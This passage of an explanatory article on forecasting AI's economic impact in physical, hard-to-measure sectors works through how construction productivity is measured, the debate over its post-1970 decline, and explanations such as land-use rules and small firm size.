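# Forecasting AI's economic impact in sectors where work is physical and output is hard to measure

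## What would a forecast for a sector like construction have to get right?

Economists usually forecast the economic effect of artificial intelligence as productivity growth, meaning how much more people will produce in an hour of work some years from now. Much of their evidence comes from work at a screen. The OECD's *Compendium of Productivity Indicators* (2026) cites studies that found sizeable gains in solving business problems, screening mammograms and answering customers, none of which involves lifting, cutting or fixing anything in place.

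In construction, repair, nursing, cooking and personal care, people do much of the job with their hands, at a particular place, on things or bodies that vary from one case to the next. Statisticians also struggle to measure how much these sectors produce, because one hospital stay or office block is seldom the same as another. Economists have argued for decades about construction's odd productivity record. By official figures, a US construction worker produced about as much in 2023 as in 1948, according to *Five Decades of Decline*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

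### From a capable machine to a larger GDP

Anyone who forecasts that AI will raise GDP through construction assumes that a machine can do some task builders now do, that it can do it more cheaply, and that firms will adopt it. They also assume that the sector will then produce more, or produce the same with fewer people, that statisticians will record the gain, and that the recorded gain will be large enough, given the size of the sector, to noticeably raise GDP.

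Economists define a job's or sector's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. An estimator who prices jobs from drawings is highly exposed, while a roofer who carries tiles up a ladder is much less exposed, at least until someone sells a robot that can do that work. Exposure doesn't account for cost. A machine that lays bricks well in a test hall may still cost too much to use on a building site, because it has to be transported there, cope with mud and half-finished floors, and have a paid technician to look after it.

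A forecast also has to interpret adoption figures carefully. The OECD cites an estimate that by November 2025 US firms using AI accounted for about 78 percent of employment, but it warns that surveys disagree because they define AI differently. A building firm that drafts its bids with a chatbot can count as an adopter even if its bricklayers work as before. Firms that adopt AI also have to retrain people and rearrange work, so their measured productivity may stagnate or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. The evidence so far is modest but positive. The OECD reports a survey of 12,000 firms in the European Union in which adopting AI raised a firm's labour productivity by 4 percent in the short run. That is an average over all kinds of firm, so it is not an estimate for builders.

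The forecast multiplies several estimates together, so their errors compound. As an invented example, suppose AI could speed up a fifth of the hours worked in construction, that it saves a quarter of the time on those hours, and that firms with half the workforce adopt it. Builders would then need 2.5 percent fewer hours for the same output. If each of the three estimates were half as large, which is well within the range of reasonable disagreement, the saving would be about 0.3 percent.

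### Ten houses, then eleven

How the gain is recorded depends on a few definitions. If a builder with a crew of twenty puts up ten identical houses in a year and sells them for $400,000 each, its gross output, or sales, is $4 million. It spends half of that on timber, concrete, hired plant and other things it buys from outside, and the remaining $2 million is its value added. The official definition, on the *Value Added by Industry* page of FRED (the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service), is the sum of employees' pay, taxes on production less subsidies, and the surplus left to the owners, which gives the same figure. GDP is the total of value added across the economy.

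Suppose a crew builds ten houses one year and eleven the next, with the same equipment and hours. Its labour productivity, which is real output per worker or per hour worked, has risen by 10 percent.

Total factor productivity (TFP), which the OECD calls multifactor productivity, compares output with all measured inputs together. Its growth is the part of output growth that increases in those inputs do not explain. Both value added and gross output give correct measures of TFP growth, but the results can differ for the same year. The firm's value added rose by 10 percent while labour and capital stayed the same, so value-added TFP rose by 10 percent. Gross output also rose by 10 percent, but building eleven houses instead of ten took 10 percent more timber and concrete. Materials make up half of the firm's costs, so its total inputs rose by 5 percent, and gross-output TFP rose by only about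 5 percent.

If the firm had bought a robot to build its eleventh house, labour productivity would still have risen by 10 percent. TFP would have risen by less, because the robot is also an input, and it might not have risen at all if the robot cost as much each year as the extra house brought in. A forecaster who expects AI to reach building sites inside expensive machines should therefore expect labour productivity to rise faster than TFP.

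Building firms do not put up identical houses, so statisticians cannot measure output just by counting them. Instead, they divide spending by a deflator, a price index that turns spending into a quantity of real output. Suppose that in the second year the firm again builds ten houses, but with better insulation, and sells them for $440,000 each instead of $400,000. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, real output has not changed. If they treat it as payment for a better house, real output has risen by 10 percent. Mistaking an improvement in quality for inflation makes real output look smaller than it is, an error called quality bias.

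Choices of this kind can change the figures for a whole economy. Zvi Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, a reprint of his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association, recalled that the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant until 1986, when officials introduced a quality-adjusted price index that fell by 15 percent a year or more. That change in measurement accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery of manufacturing productivity in the 1980s.

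### A late gain or a hidden one

Physical work may delay the effect of AI, because machines that can handle things on site must first be developed, pay for themselves and spread. Poor measurement may hide the effect once it arrives. People often confuse these two problems because construction has both, but other sectors have only one or neither.

| | Output fairly well measured | Output badly measured |
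|---|---|---|
| Mostly physical work | Car making | Construction |
| Less physical work | Telecoms | Teaching |

If productivity in construction stays flat after AI arrives, the reason will be ambiguous. Robots may never have got beyond testing, or builders may have put up better buildings while the deflator counted the improvement as higher prices. In car making, flat productivity would most likely mean that the technology had not done much yet, since cars are easy to count and statisticians have long experience of adjusting their prices for new features. In teaching, software can reach a classroom in weeks and might help children learn to read sooner, but a school has no obvious unit of output and often no price, so a real gain could barely show up in GDP. Telecoms should show an effect early and fairly clearly.

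The grid is coarse, since telecoms firms send people up masts and builders employ many people at desks. Measured productivity can also grow in sectors where output is hard to measure. The OECD found that TFP grew fastest in 2024 in information and communication services and in professional services such as law and consulting, even though legal work is among the hardest in the economy to measure. AI use is widespread in both sectors, but the OECD treats the link between AI and this growth as tentative.

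Griliches imagined a scale of "degrees of measurability" with wheat production at one end and lawyers' services at the other, and he divided the economy roughly in two. He classed agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport, communications and public utilities as measurable. He classed construction, trade, finance, other services and government as unmeasurable because statisticians had no real output measures or suitable deflators for large parts of them. The two ends of his scale also differ in the kind of work involved, since growing wheat is manual work and giving legal advice is desk work.

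The measurable sectors made up 48.7 percent of the US economy in 1947 and 30.9 percent in 1990. In official figures for the third quarter of 2025, the same sectors made up between 16 and 22 percent, depending on how much of today's information sector counts as communications. The industry classification has changed since 1990, so the comparison is rough, but the share has clearly fallen.

Griliches used the division to explain why heavy spending on computers had not shown up in productivity. He found that over three-quarters of that spending had gone to sectors whose output nobody could measure well, so its effects were "largely invisible in the data". He inferred the missing gains from visible changes in how banks and airlines worked, which are reasonable evidence that something improved but weak evidence of how much.

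His own figures show why the argument does not apply to construction. In 1992 finance, insurance and real estate took 37.8 percent of US investment in computers and office machinery. Construction took 0.2 percent, although it made up more than 4 percent of the economy. Some computing reached building sites indirectly, through architects and engineers whose spending is counted under other services. But construction bought almost no computers itself, so there was little direct gain for bad statistics to miss. Its problem in that episode was mainly low adoption rather than a faulty deflator.

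Because of this distinction, a forecaster can be right about how many homes, repairs and operations people will get but wrong about the official productivity figure, even when both predictions rest on the same reasoning. Few GDP forecasters specify which of the two they are predicting.

### How much construction weighs

The last step in the chain, from the sector to GDP, depends on the sector's size. The table's shares of GDP are calculated from dollar figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). The shares of employment for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics; those for construction and health care are worked back from its projections to 2035 and are approximate.

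| US sector | Value added, % of GDP | Gross output, % of GDP | Employment, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.3 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| Health and social care (private) | 7.7 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Accommodation and food | 3.2 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Other services, including repair | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

These tables group repair under "other services" with hairdressers, laundries, churches and clubs, so the repair industry accounts for at most 2.1 percent of GDP. The employment column understates construction because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the self-employed separately, as 5.8 percent of all employment, and many of them work in the building trades.

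Together the four sectors account for about 17 percent of GDP and 31 percent of jobs. The gap comes mostly from health care and from hotels and restaurants, which employ many people for each dollar of value added. An error about these sectors therefore affects a forecast of employment more than a forecast of GDP.

Sectors' shares of GDP change slowly. Education, health and social care together made up 8.7 percent of GDP in every quarter from the second of 2025 to the second of 2026, according to FRED. Construction's share was 3.9 percent in 1947 and 4.4 percent in 1990, in the figures Griliches used, and has hardly changed since. Manufacturing's share fell from 28.1 percent to 9.5 percent over the same period.

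The usual way to turn a sector's gain into a gain for the economy is a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, and many forecasts of AI's effect rest on it. Hulten's theorem holds that, to a first approximation, the growth of TFP in the whole economy is the sum of the sectors' TFP growth rates, each multiplied by a weight:

g ≈ D₁g₁ + D₂g₂ + … + Dₙgₙ, where Dᵢ = gross output of sector i ÷ GDP

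Here g is the growth of aggregate TFP, gᵢ is the growth of gross-output TFP in sector i, and Dᵢ is the sector's Domar weight, named after the economist Evsey Domar. Domar weights add up to more than one (about 1.7 for the United States in 2025) because gross output counts a plank once when the sawmill sells it and again in the price of the house. This double counting is intentional, because a more productive sawmill also makes the builder's output cheaper, and the larger weight includes that second benefit.

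Value-added TFP needs a different weight, the sector's share of GDP in value added. The OECD uses the same share when it adds up the growth of labour productivity within industries. If every US builder matched the firm with the eleven houses, either route would give the same answer:

- Gross-output TFP rises by 5 percent. Multiplied by construction's Domar weight of 8.1 percent, that adds about 0.4 percent to aggregate TFP.
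- Value-added TFP rises by 10 percent. Multiplied by construction's value-added share of 4.3 percent, that also adds about 0.4 percent.

Multiplying the 10 percent by the Domar weight would give 0.8 percent, twice the correct figure of 0.4 percent, and multiplying the 5 percent by the value-added share would give only 0.2 percent. The 0.4 percent is a one-time increase in the level of output. If builders took ten years to achieve it, annual growth would be about 0.04 percentage points higher over that period.

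Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets without serious distortions, and it is exact only for small changes, since a large gain in one sector changes prices and therefore the weights. It also takes the stock of capital as given, and construction makes much of that stock, including factories, offices, roads and homes. When buildings become cheaper, other sectors can put up more of them, and GDP keeps rising for years after builders become more productive. The Richmond Fed cites a 2022 paper in which Andrew Foerster and three co-authors attributed about a third of the decline in trend US growth since the Second World War to construction alone, far more than a weight of 8 percent would imply. That estimate depends on their model of how sectors supply one another with capital. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though, so a Domar weight is a reasonable guide to the effect of better building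 over two or three years but probably understates it over several decades.

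## Has construction productivity really fallen?

The Richmond Fed reports that, by official figures, output per US construction worker fell by more than 30 percent between 1970 and 2020, while output per worker across the whole economy doubled. Goldman Sachs finds a 30 percent fall between 1970 and 2024. Builders adopted nail guns, factory-made components and design software over the same decades, so many economists have doubted the fall and suspected errors in the price indexes used to calculate it.

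Forecasters usually add the effect of AI to a baseline extrapolated from the past trend. A baseline that extends the official decline for another ten years ends about 7 percent lower than one that assumes no change. That difference is larger than the 4 percent short-run gain the OECD reports for European firms that adopted AI.

### How statisticians turn spending into buildings

To measure construction productivity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds up the real output of 22 subsectors and divides the total by the hours worked in the whole industry. The subsectors include new houses, new apartment buildings, home improvements, offices, factories, power lines and highways. Measuring productivity for each subsector is difficult because some workers move between them. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2025) describes the bureau's method in detail.

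Statisticians estimate construction output by dividing the spending in each subsector by a deflator. For apartment and nonresidential buildings, the Census Bureau measures spending by asking builders each month to estimate the value of the work they have done. For new houses, it starts from sale prices and assumes a typical schedule of work from start to finish. For home improvements, it uses a survey of household spending. The table groups the price indexes that statisticians used as deflators, with the shares of construction output that Garcia and Molloy calculated.

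| Price index | Share of construction output, 1987–2019 (%) | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Census index for new single-family houses | 46.5 | Sale prices, adjusted for size and some features |
| Two indexes for apartment buildings | 4.8 | Sale prices since 2005; estimated costs before that |
| Producer price indexes for offices, schools, warehouses, factories and health-care buildings | 10.0 | Itemised costs of a specific type of building |
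| Bureau of Economic Analysis indexes for nonresidential buildings | 8.1 | Estimated labour and material costs |
| Turner Building Cost Index | 8.3 | Building costs, as estimated by a large contractor |
| Four indexes of input costs | 22.6 | Wages, materials, and the cost of utility and telephone works |

New houses make up 31.6 of the 46.5 points in the first row. Home improvements, for which statisticians average the house index with two others, add 6.6, and nonresidential buildings add the remaining 8.3. Until 1997 officials deflated all nonresidential construction with a simple average of the house index and the Turner index, and they still do so for hotels. An error in the house index therefore affects nearly half of the sector's measured output.

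The Census Bureau builds the house index using hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the value of a new house. The features include floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, a garage, the type of outside wall, and heating and air conditioning. The Bureau repeats the estimate every period and calculates how much the price of a fixed bundle of features has changed. When a house is sold with its land, the Bureau counts 84 percent of the sale price as the value of the building.

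If builders add a third bathroom and charge for it, the regression counts the extra money as more output. But if they replace a laminate kitchen counter with granite, it counts the extra money as inflation, because it has no variable for counters. It also has none for the energy efficiency of windows or the durability of materials, so improvements in quality could bias the measured price increase upward.

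Input-cost indexes cause a different problem, because they miss gains in efficiency. Suppose a crew learns to lay a road in 10 percent fewer hours and cuts its price to match. The wage index does not change, so statisticians divide a smaller bill by the same index. Recorded output falls as much as hours do, even though the road is the same, and measured productivity stays flat. Garcia and Molloy estimate that this lowered the sector's measured productivity growth by only about 0.08 percentage points a year.

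### After 1970, building became much dearer

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) makes the best-known case that the decline is real. The February 2022 draft estimated that value added per worker fell by about 40 percent between 1970 and 2020, or 1 percent a year. Later accounts of the work report a fall of just over 30 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. The paper is now a chapter in *Technology, Productivity, and Economic Growth* (edited by Basu, Eldridge and colleagues, 2025).

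From 1950 to 1969, the price indexes for construction and GDP rose at nearly the same rate, 2.40 and 2.42 percent a year. From 1970 on, the construction index rose by 5.47 percent a year and the GDP index by 3.37 percent. Over fifty years, that gap makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else. Construction's share of nominal GDP stayed close to 4.3 percent, so the amount of construction people get for their money must have fallen a lot relative to everything else they buy.

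When Goolsbee and Syverson deflated construction output with the GDP price index, construction productivity grew from 1950 to 2020 instead of falling, and nearly kept pace with the whole economy. They warn that this does not prove the construction price index wrong. Deflating by the GDP index measures how much of everything else a builder's output could buy. By that measure, even a trade that never changed its methods would show rising productivity if its prices kept up with wages elsewhere.

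They then looked for causes of rising building prices other than falling productivity. The prices of materials rose about as fast as prices in general. Pay per worker rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the rest of the economy. Profit margins averaged 1.6 percent and barely widened. So either builders used more labour and materials for each unit of output, or the buildings improved in ways the index missed.

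Goolsbee and Syverson doubt that unmeasured improvements in quality explain the fall in measured productivity, because better materials and more skilled workers would have raised input prices. But builders can also improve a house by using more of the same inputs, such as extra insulation or a second coat of paint, which would not change the price of insulation or paint. Goolsbee and Syverson's evidence therefore rules out only improvements that came from more expensive inputs.

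They also found that builders have got less and less output from each unit of materials since the late 1960s. This gives only limited support for a fall in productivity, because the output figures depend on the disputed price indexes. The same problem affects *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (2026), which attributes about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996, in the United States and abroad, to falling TFP. Economists use output prices to calculate TFP, so an index that overstates price growth would also make TFP appear to fall.

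Errors in counting workers cannot explain the fall. Three separate series on construction employment moved almost exactly together before and after 1970, and all three grew more slowly after 1970. The statistics also miss some of the undocumented immigrants whom building firms employ, and counting them all would lower measured productivity.

### Counting houses instead of dollars

Goolsbee and Syverson avoided deflators by dividing the number of homes completed each year by the number of employees in homebuilding. Builders of single-family houses completed an average of 2.63 houses per employee in the first five years after 1990 and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. For apartment buildings, the average fell from 10.6 units to 10.0. These are declines of about 0.4 percent a year for houses and 0.2 percent for apartments. Fitted trend lines show a steeper decline of roughly 1 percent a year for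 both, because they also reflect the deep slump after 2007.

The average new single-family house also grew, from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Measured in floor area, output per employee in single-family building rose by about 0.5 percent a year after 1990, while labour productivity in the whole economy grew by 2 percent a year. For apartments, floor area per employee showed no clear trend.

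These counts have their own weakness because they leave out many of the workers. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) reports that building 100 square feet of house now takes about 86.5 hours of labour. In Goolsbee and Syverson's figures, the average homebuilding employee accounted for 7,120 square feet a year, which at that rate would take about 6,200 hours, or about three people working full time. Most of the labour must therefore come from subcontractors, such as plumbers and roofers, who are not on the homebuilding payroll. If builders hired more subcontractors, floor area per employee would rise even if nobody worked any faster.

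An older employment series, covering 1972 to 2002, instead overcounts the workers who build new houses, because it includes people who repair and remodel existing ones. Potter notes that renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half. Homes per employee in the employment series fell from 3.1 to 2.1, but the growth of remodelling probably explains some of the fall.

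Labour hours per square foot avoid both problems, and they have hardly changed since the 1960s. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study that Potter cites found that 100 square feet of new housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Today's figure is 86.5 hours, but it comes from the guides that contractors use to price jobs, so it is not strictly comparable, and today's houses have more bathrooms, wiring and insulation. Still, productivity growth of even 1 percent a year since 1962 would have cut the hours by almost half.

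### How much better did houses get?

Garcia and Molloy, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used three methods to try to measure the improvements that the house index misses.

Garcia and Molloy began with the cost estimates that R.S. Means publishes for contractors. These guides specify a house in far more detail than the Census regression does, including the type of roof and kitchen counter, which let them price nearly the same house in 1987 and 2019. For eight types of house, the cost rose by 2.7 to 3.6 percent a year, averaging 3.2 percent. The Census index also rose by 3.2 percent a year, which suggests it has no quality bias. The guides' descriptions of an average house changed little. In both years it had two-by-four studs, half-inch drywall and asphalt shingles, although the 2019 house had insulated foundations, a bigger water heater and an extra coat of paint.

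Garcia and Molloy also looked at measures of quality that the Census Bureau does not use. Tax assessors in many counties grade new houses, and a house with a high grade sells for about 18 percent more than a similar house with a lower one. Even under the extreme assumption that no new house in 1987 deserved the high grade and every new house in 2019 did, the bias would be only 0.5 to 0.6 points a year. The actual share of new houses with a high grade rose from 46 percent in 2000–2004 to 52 percent in 2014–2019, though assessors may grade houses against others of the same year.

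Energy efficiency is easier to value. Households in homes built after 2000 used about $740 less energy a year than those in homes of the same size and region built in the 1970s and 1980s. That saving is worth about $14,000 at a return of 5.3 percent a year, or 7 percent of the value of the average building. Spread over thirty years, that is a little over 0.2 percentage points a year.

Their last method came from the economist Emily Oster, who devised a way to estimate how far unrecorded features could distort a result. Garcia and Molloy compared the values of houses built in 1970–1989 with those built in 2000–2019. Measured in logarithms, the gap was 1.191. It shrank to 0.989 once they controlled for size, bathrooms and other recorded features, and the share of the variation in house values that they could explain rose from 48 to 66 percent. They then assumed that unrecorded features matter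 as much as recorded ones, and that all features together would explain 1.3 times as much of the variation, or 85.8 percent. The part of the gap that is a true price increase is then:

0.989 − (1.191 − 0.989) × (0.858 − 0.66) ÷ (0.66 − 0.48) ≈ 0.767

Assuming that unrecorded quality improved as much as recorded quality lowers the price increase over thirty years from about 3.4 percent a year to 2.6 percent, so quality bias could be as large as 0.8 points a year. That assumption is generous because recorded quality improved so much. The share of new houses with at least three bathrooms, for example, rose from 11 to 35 percent over those thirty years. The same method gave a bias of only 0.2 points a year when applied to sale records from 2000 to 2019.

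To get from houses to the whole sector, Garcia and Molloy applied the full 0.8 points to the Census indexes for houses and apartments, which cover 48.8 percent of output. They applied half of that to the cost-based indexes about which they knew least, covering another 28 percent, and assumed no quality bias in the rest. This gives:

0.8 × 0.488 + 0.4 × 0.283 ≈ 0.5 points a year

Including the small error from input-cost indexes, the measurement errors total 0.58 percentage points a year. Published productivity fell by 0.45 percent a year between 1987 and 2019, so corrected productivity rose by 0.13 percent a year. Productivity in services, the next slowest major industry, grew by 1.2 percent a year.

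They tested only houses this way and assumed the size of the bias for offices, hospitals and factories, which may have improved more than houses did. But even if every index in the sector had the largest bias they found for houses, productivity would have grown by only about 0.4 percent a year.

Garcia and Molloy also cite a McKinsey study of 38 countries, in which construction productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year in 22 and fell in 12, as evidence that American measurement errors are not to blame. But statisticians elsewhere may make the same errors, which weakens this evidence. In Canada, for example, official construction productivity grew by 0.53 percent a year between 1981 and 2006. According to *Can Measurement Error Explain the Weakness of Productivity Growth*, input-cost indexes may have understated this growth by up to 0.44 percentage points a year.

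### Evidence that builders did improve

The best evidence against a general decline comes from researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Productivity Growth in Construction* (Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues, 2016) measured labour productivity in four subsectors that each had their own price index, first counting only the builders' own workers and then adding an estimate of subcontractors' labour.

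| Subsector | Period | Growth a year, own labour (%) | Growth a year, with subcontractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family houses | 1987–2014 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Apartment buildings | 1987–2014 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Highways and bridges | 2002–2014 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Industrial buildings | 2006–2014 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Productivity rose in all four series, however Sveikauskas and colleagues counted labour. The second set of figures is the better guide, because the first counts work done by other firms as the builders' own. The second set is also less certain, because the researchers had to assume that a dollar of alterations takes twice as much labour as a dollar of new building, and a dollar of repairs three times as much. The two nonresidential series are short. Paul Teicholz, an engineer at Stanford who has studied construction productivity for decades, told the trade magazine ENR that it was too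 early to accept the numbers.

For single-family houses, Sveikauskas and colleagues used the same Census price index that Garcia and Molloy tested, so a better deflator cannot explain their more favourable result. Their result differs because they counted only the labour that went into new houses and removed the effect of booms and slumps in homebuilding. The four subsectors made up 19.4 percent of construction output in 2012. They exclude remodelling, repair and most of the specialist trades, where Sveikauskas and colleagues say productivity growth may be much weaker.

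A sector's average productivity can also fall when labour moves to its less productive parts, even if no part gets worse. Sveikauskas and colleagues estimate that such shifts cut construction's productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year between 1987 and 2012, which is almost as large as the whole published decline. This may be an overestimate, because they measured productivity as sales per hour of a firm's own labour, which makes a builder who subcontracts most of the work look more productive than a painting firm that does its own. Even adding the full 0.4 points to Garcia and Molloy's corrected figure gives growth of only about 0.5 percent a year.

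In a 1985 paper, Steven Allen found a similar shift between 1968 and 1978, when workers moved from large civil and commercial projects to building houses, which takes more labour per dollar of output. He estimated that this shift lowered the sector's productivity by 4.5 percent over the decade, and he attributed about half of the total decline to faulty deflators. We can infer little about recent decades from his results, because officials have replaced many of those indexes and single-family building has stopped growing as a share of the sector. But he covered the years when the decline began, while Garcia and Molloy's tests start only in 1987. Bad measurement is therefore more likely to explain the early part of the fall than the later part.

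Paul Goodrum and two colleagues examined single tasks instead of whole buildings. Using contractors' guides, they compared the hours needed for 200 activities in 1976 and 1998 and found that productivity had risen by 31 percent on average, or about 1.2 percent a year. Potter made a similar comparison of 40 tasks, using guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003, and found no average gain. The difference may come from the choice of tasks or years.

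Even if Goodrum's result is right, buildings did not necessarily take less labour to put up. Crews now do additional tasks, such as fitting metal ties that hold a roof down in a hurricane, and these can use up the hours saved on the old ones. Garcia and Molloy note that the average single-family house took 6.2 months to build in the mid-1980s and 7.0 months in 2019. Forecasts that add up the time AI saves on each task could overstate the total saving if new tasks are added in the same way.

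### Fifty years under four price indexes

Estimates of real output per construction worker depend heavily on the deflator. Suppose the money value of output per worker grows by 4.5 percent a year for fifty years, which is close to what happened after 1970. It ends up about nine times as high. The table shows real output per worker under different deflators, starting from 100.

| Price index | Price rise a year (%) | Real growth a year (%) | Real output per worker after 50 years |
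|---|---|---|---|
| Construction index | 5.47 | −0.9 | 63 |
| Construction index, less 0.5 points | 4.97 | −0.4 | 80 |
| Construction index, less 1 point | 4.47 | 0.0 | 101 |
| GDP index | 3.37 | +1.1 | 172 |

The same workers, paid the same money, can appear 37 percent less productive or 72 percent more productive, depending on how their output is measured. Garcia and Molloy's largest correction for quality, 0.5 percentage points, removes nearly half of the measured fall in productivity.

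The correction should probably be larger here, however. Garcia and Molloy estimated the bias in the price of finished buildings, while Goolsbee and Syverson used an index for value added, which leaves out materials. Materials make up about half the cost of a building, so if real output is 5 percent higher than statisticians thought and the quantity of materials is unchanged, value added must be about 10 percent higher. A bias of 0.5 points in the price of buildings therefore becomes a bias of about 1 point in the price of value added. With that correction, productivity is flat, which agrees with the 0.13 percent a year that Garcia and Molloy found using a different method.

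The most plausible reading of the evidence is that construction productivity has been flat. The estimated 30 percent fall is probably too large, since it depends on the one measure that magnifies any error in the price of buildings. For productivity to have grown nearly as fast as in the rest of the economy, the value-added price index would have to have overstated inflation by about 2 percentage points a year for half a century. No test has found a quality bias that large, and the hours needed to build a square foot of house point to no growth.

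### What the stall cost the economy

Goolsbee and Syverson calculated that if construction's labour productivity had grown by 1 percent a year since 1970, instead of falling by 1 percent a year, productivity in the whole economy would have grown about 0.18 percentage points a year faster, and American workers would have been about 10 percent more productive by 2020. The Richmond Fed repeats the estimate. If it is right, construction would be responsible for a large part of the country's slow growth.

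They got 0.18 by multiplying the difference of 2 points by construction's average Domar weight of 0.090. But their measure of labour productivity is value added per worker, which calls for the sector's share of GDP instead, 4.3 percent by their own figures:

- With the Domar weight: 2 × 0.090 = 0.18 points a year, or about 9 percent after fifty years.
- With the value-added share: 2 × 0.043 = 0.086 points a year, or about 4 percent after fifty years.

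The estimate is therefore about twice what it should be. It also depends on how much productivity really fell. If the decline was 0.7 percent a year, as the later figure implies, the loss is 0.07 points a year. If productivity was flat, the loss is 0.04 points, or about 2 percent of output per worker after fifty years. These figures, like Goolsbee and Syverson's own, leave out what other sectors would have gained from cheaper buildings.

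## Why did construction stall when manufacturing did not?

The number of homes started per construction worker in the United States was flat from 1900 to the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, and then fell, according to *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023). During the rise, it often grew faster than cars per worker in the motor industry. The two have diverged widely since then. By 2022 the average employee of a general building contractor accounted for 0.98 new homes, compared with 0.96 in 1939, while a car worker's output had risen from about 5 cars a year to 25.

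The series is rough because D'Amico and colleagues had to estimate the number of contractors' employees in many of the years before 1990. They also accept that adjusting for larger houses and the growth of renovation could erase the fall since 1970. The earlier rise is harder to dismiss as measurement error, because building prices only kept pace with other prices in the 1950s and 1960s, even as wages rose.

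Mud, rain and awkward sites were as common in 1950 as in 1980, so they cannot by themselves explain why progress stopped. Either something else changed, or builders had already made the improvements that were possible under those conditions.

### From the planning board to the small firm

The best-known builders of the boom were Levitt & Sons, who bought 1,400 acres of Long Island farmland in 1947. By 1948 they were finishing more than 35 houses a day. They divided the work into 26 steps and gave each step its own crew, which moved from house to house along rows of nearly identical houses. This was in effect an assembly line in which the workers moved instead of the product. The method only works if a builder can get permission for thousands of houses in one place.

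D'Amico and colleagues argue that local land-use rules, which multiplied in the 1970s, made such permission much harder to get. In their model, a planning board approves a project of b homes with probability:

a(b) = (b₀ ÷ b)^ρ

Here b₀ is the size of a project small enough to be certain of approval, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the strictness of the rules. If b₀ is one home and ρ is 0.5, a project of 4 homes has a 50 percent chance of approval and a project of 100 homes has a 10 percent chance. A rejected project earns the builder nothing, so builders propose smaller projects.

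Small projects keep firms small because a boss can watch two sites of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred sites of two. The model expresses this through the productivity of a builder's s-th project:

z = A × K^(1/κ) × s^(−1/ω)

A is the builder's talent, K is the amount spent on technology, κ sets how fast the returns to that spending diminish, and ω measures how well the builder manages many sites. If ω is 2, the fourth project is half as productive as the first.

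Small firms have little reason to invest in new methods. A hypothetical scheduling system that costs $1 million a year would add $1,000 to the cost of each house for a firm that builds a thousand houses a year, and $100,000 for a firm that builds ten.

D'Amico and colleagues explain how regulation could grow in both sectors while productivity stalled only in construction. Manufacturers face plenty of regulation, but regulators mostly check a factory after it opens, and its owner can move it elsewhere. The cost of complying is also largely fixed, so it tends to drive out small firms, and the larger ones that survive have more reason to invest.

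### How much would bigger builders produce?

Building firms are small. About two-fifths of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent of manufacturing workers. Large developments also supply a smaller share of new houses than they once did. D'Amico and colleagues grouped neighbouring houses of the same age into projects and found that the share of new houses supplied by the largest 1 percent of projects fell from 37 percent in 1950–51 to 24 percent in 2018–19.

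The typical project did not shrink, however, because it was a single house throughout. If a house in a large development takes half as much labour as one built elsewhere, the drop from 37 to 24 percent would have lowered homes per worker by only about 7 percent. Most of the damage would then have to come through lost investment in new methods, and the evidence on the timing of that loss is mixed. Construction's share of American patents has fallen continuously since 1909, long before the rules tightened, but the number of construction patents fell furthest behind other industries after the late 1960s.

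Two other explanations for builders' small projects, that buyers want individual houses and that land has run out, fit the evidence poorly. Houses in large developments sell at a discount of less than 2 percent to similar houses elsewhere, and Potter found little sign that demand for unique homes holds builders back. Land is plentiful around Atlanta, yet developers there buy parcels of much the same size as developers in other cities. Atlanta's rules are also much looser than San Francisco's, so its projects should be noticeably larger if strict rules were the main reason for small ones.

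D'Amico and colleagues calculated how much output per employee would rise if construction workers were distributed across firm sizes in the same proportions as manufacturing workers. Larger firms are more productive partly because good firms grow, so the answer depends on how much of the productivity difference is caused by size. They could not measure that share, so they tried three values.

| Share of the link that is causal | Rise in homes per employee (%) | Rise in revenue per employee (%) |
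|---|---|---|
| All | 119 | 90 |
| Half | 60 | 45 |
| One-tenth | 12 | 9 |

D'Amico and colleagues kept 60 percent as their headline figure in the April 2026 version of the paper, but it is probably too high. It rests on the finding that firms with 500 or more employees build over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. Big builders subcontract much of the work, which inflates their output per employee. When they subtracted payments to subcontractors from revenue, D'Amico and colleagues found that a firm with 10 percent more employees earned only about 1 percent more per employee. At that rate, a firm of 500 earns about 60 percent more per employee than a firm of four, a much smaller gap than fourfold.

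A similar calculation for Australia by CEDA, a research organisation, gives a 12 percent gain in the whole industry's revenue, according to Aussienomics' *Fix land use regulations fix construction productivity*. That would be worthwhile, but spread over fifty years it is only about 0.2 percent a year. The comparison with manufacturing also does little to explain what changed in 1970, because building firms were already much smaller than manufacturers before then.

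### Where permits take longest

If land-use rules slowed builders down, productivity should have grown more slowly in places with stricter rules. Garcia and Molloy tested this by estimating productivity growth in homebuilding for each state and about 300 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2019. They multiplied the number of single-family homes permitted by their average size, divided by the number of construction workers, and added 0.8 percent a year for unmeasured quality.

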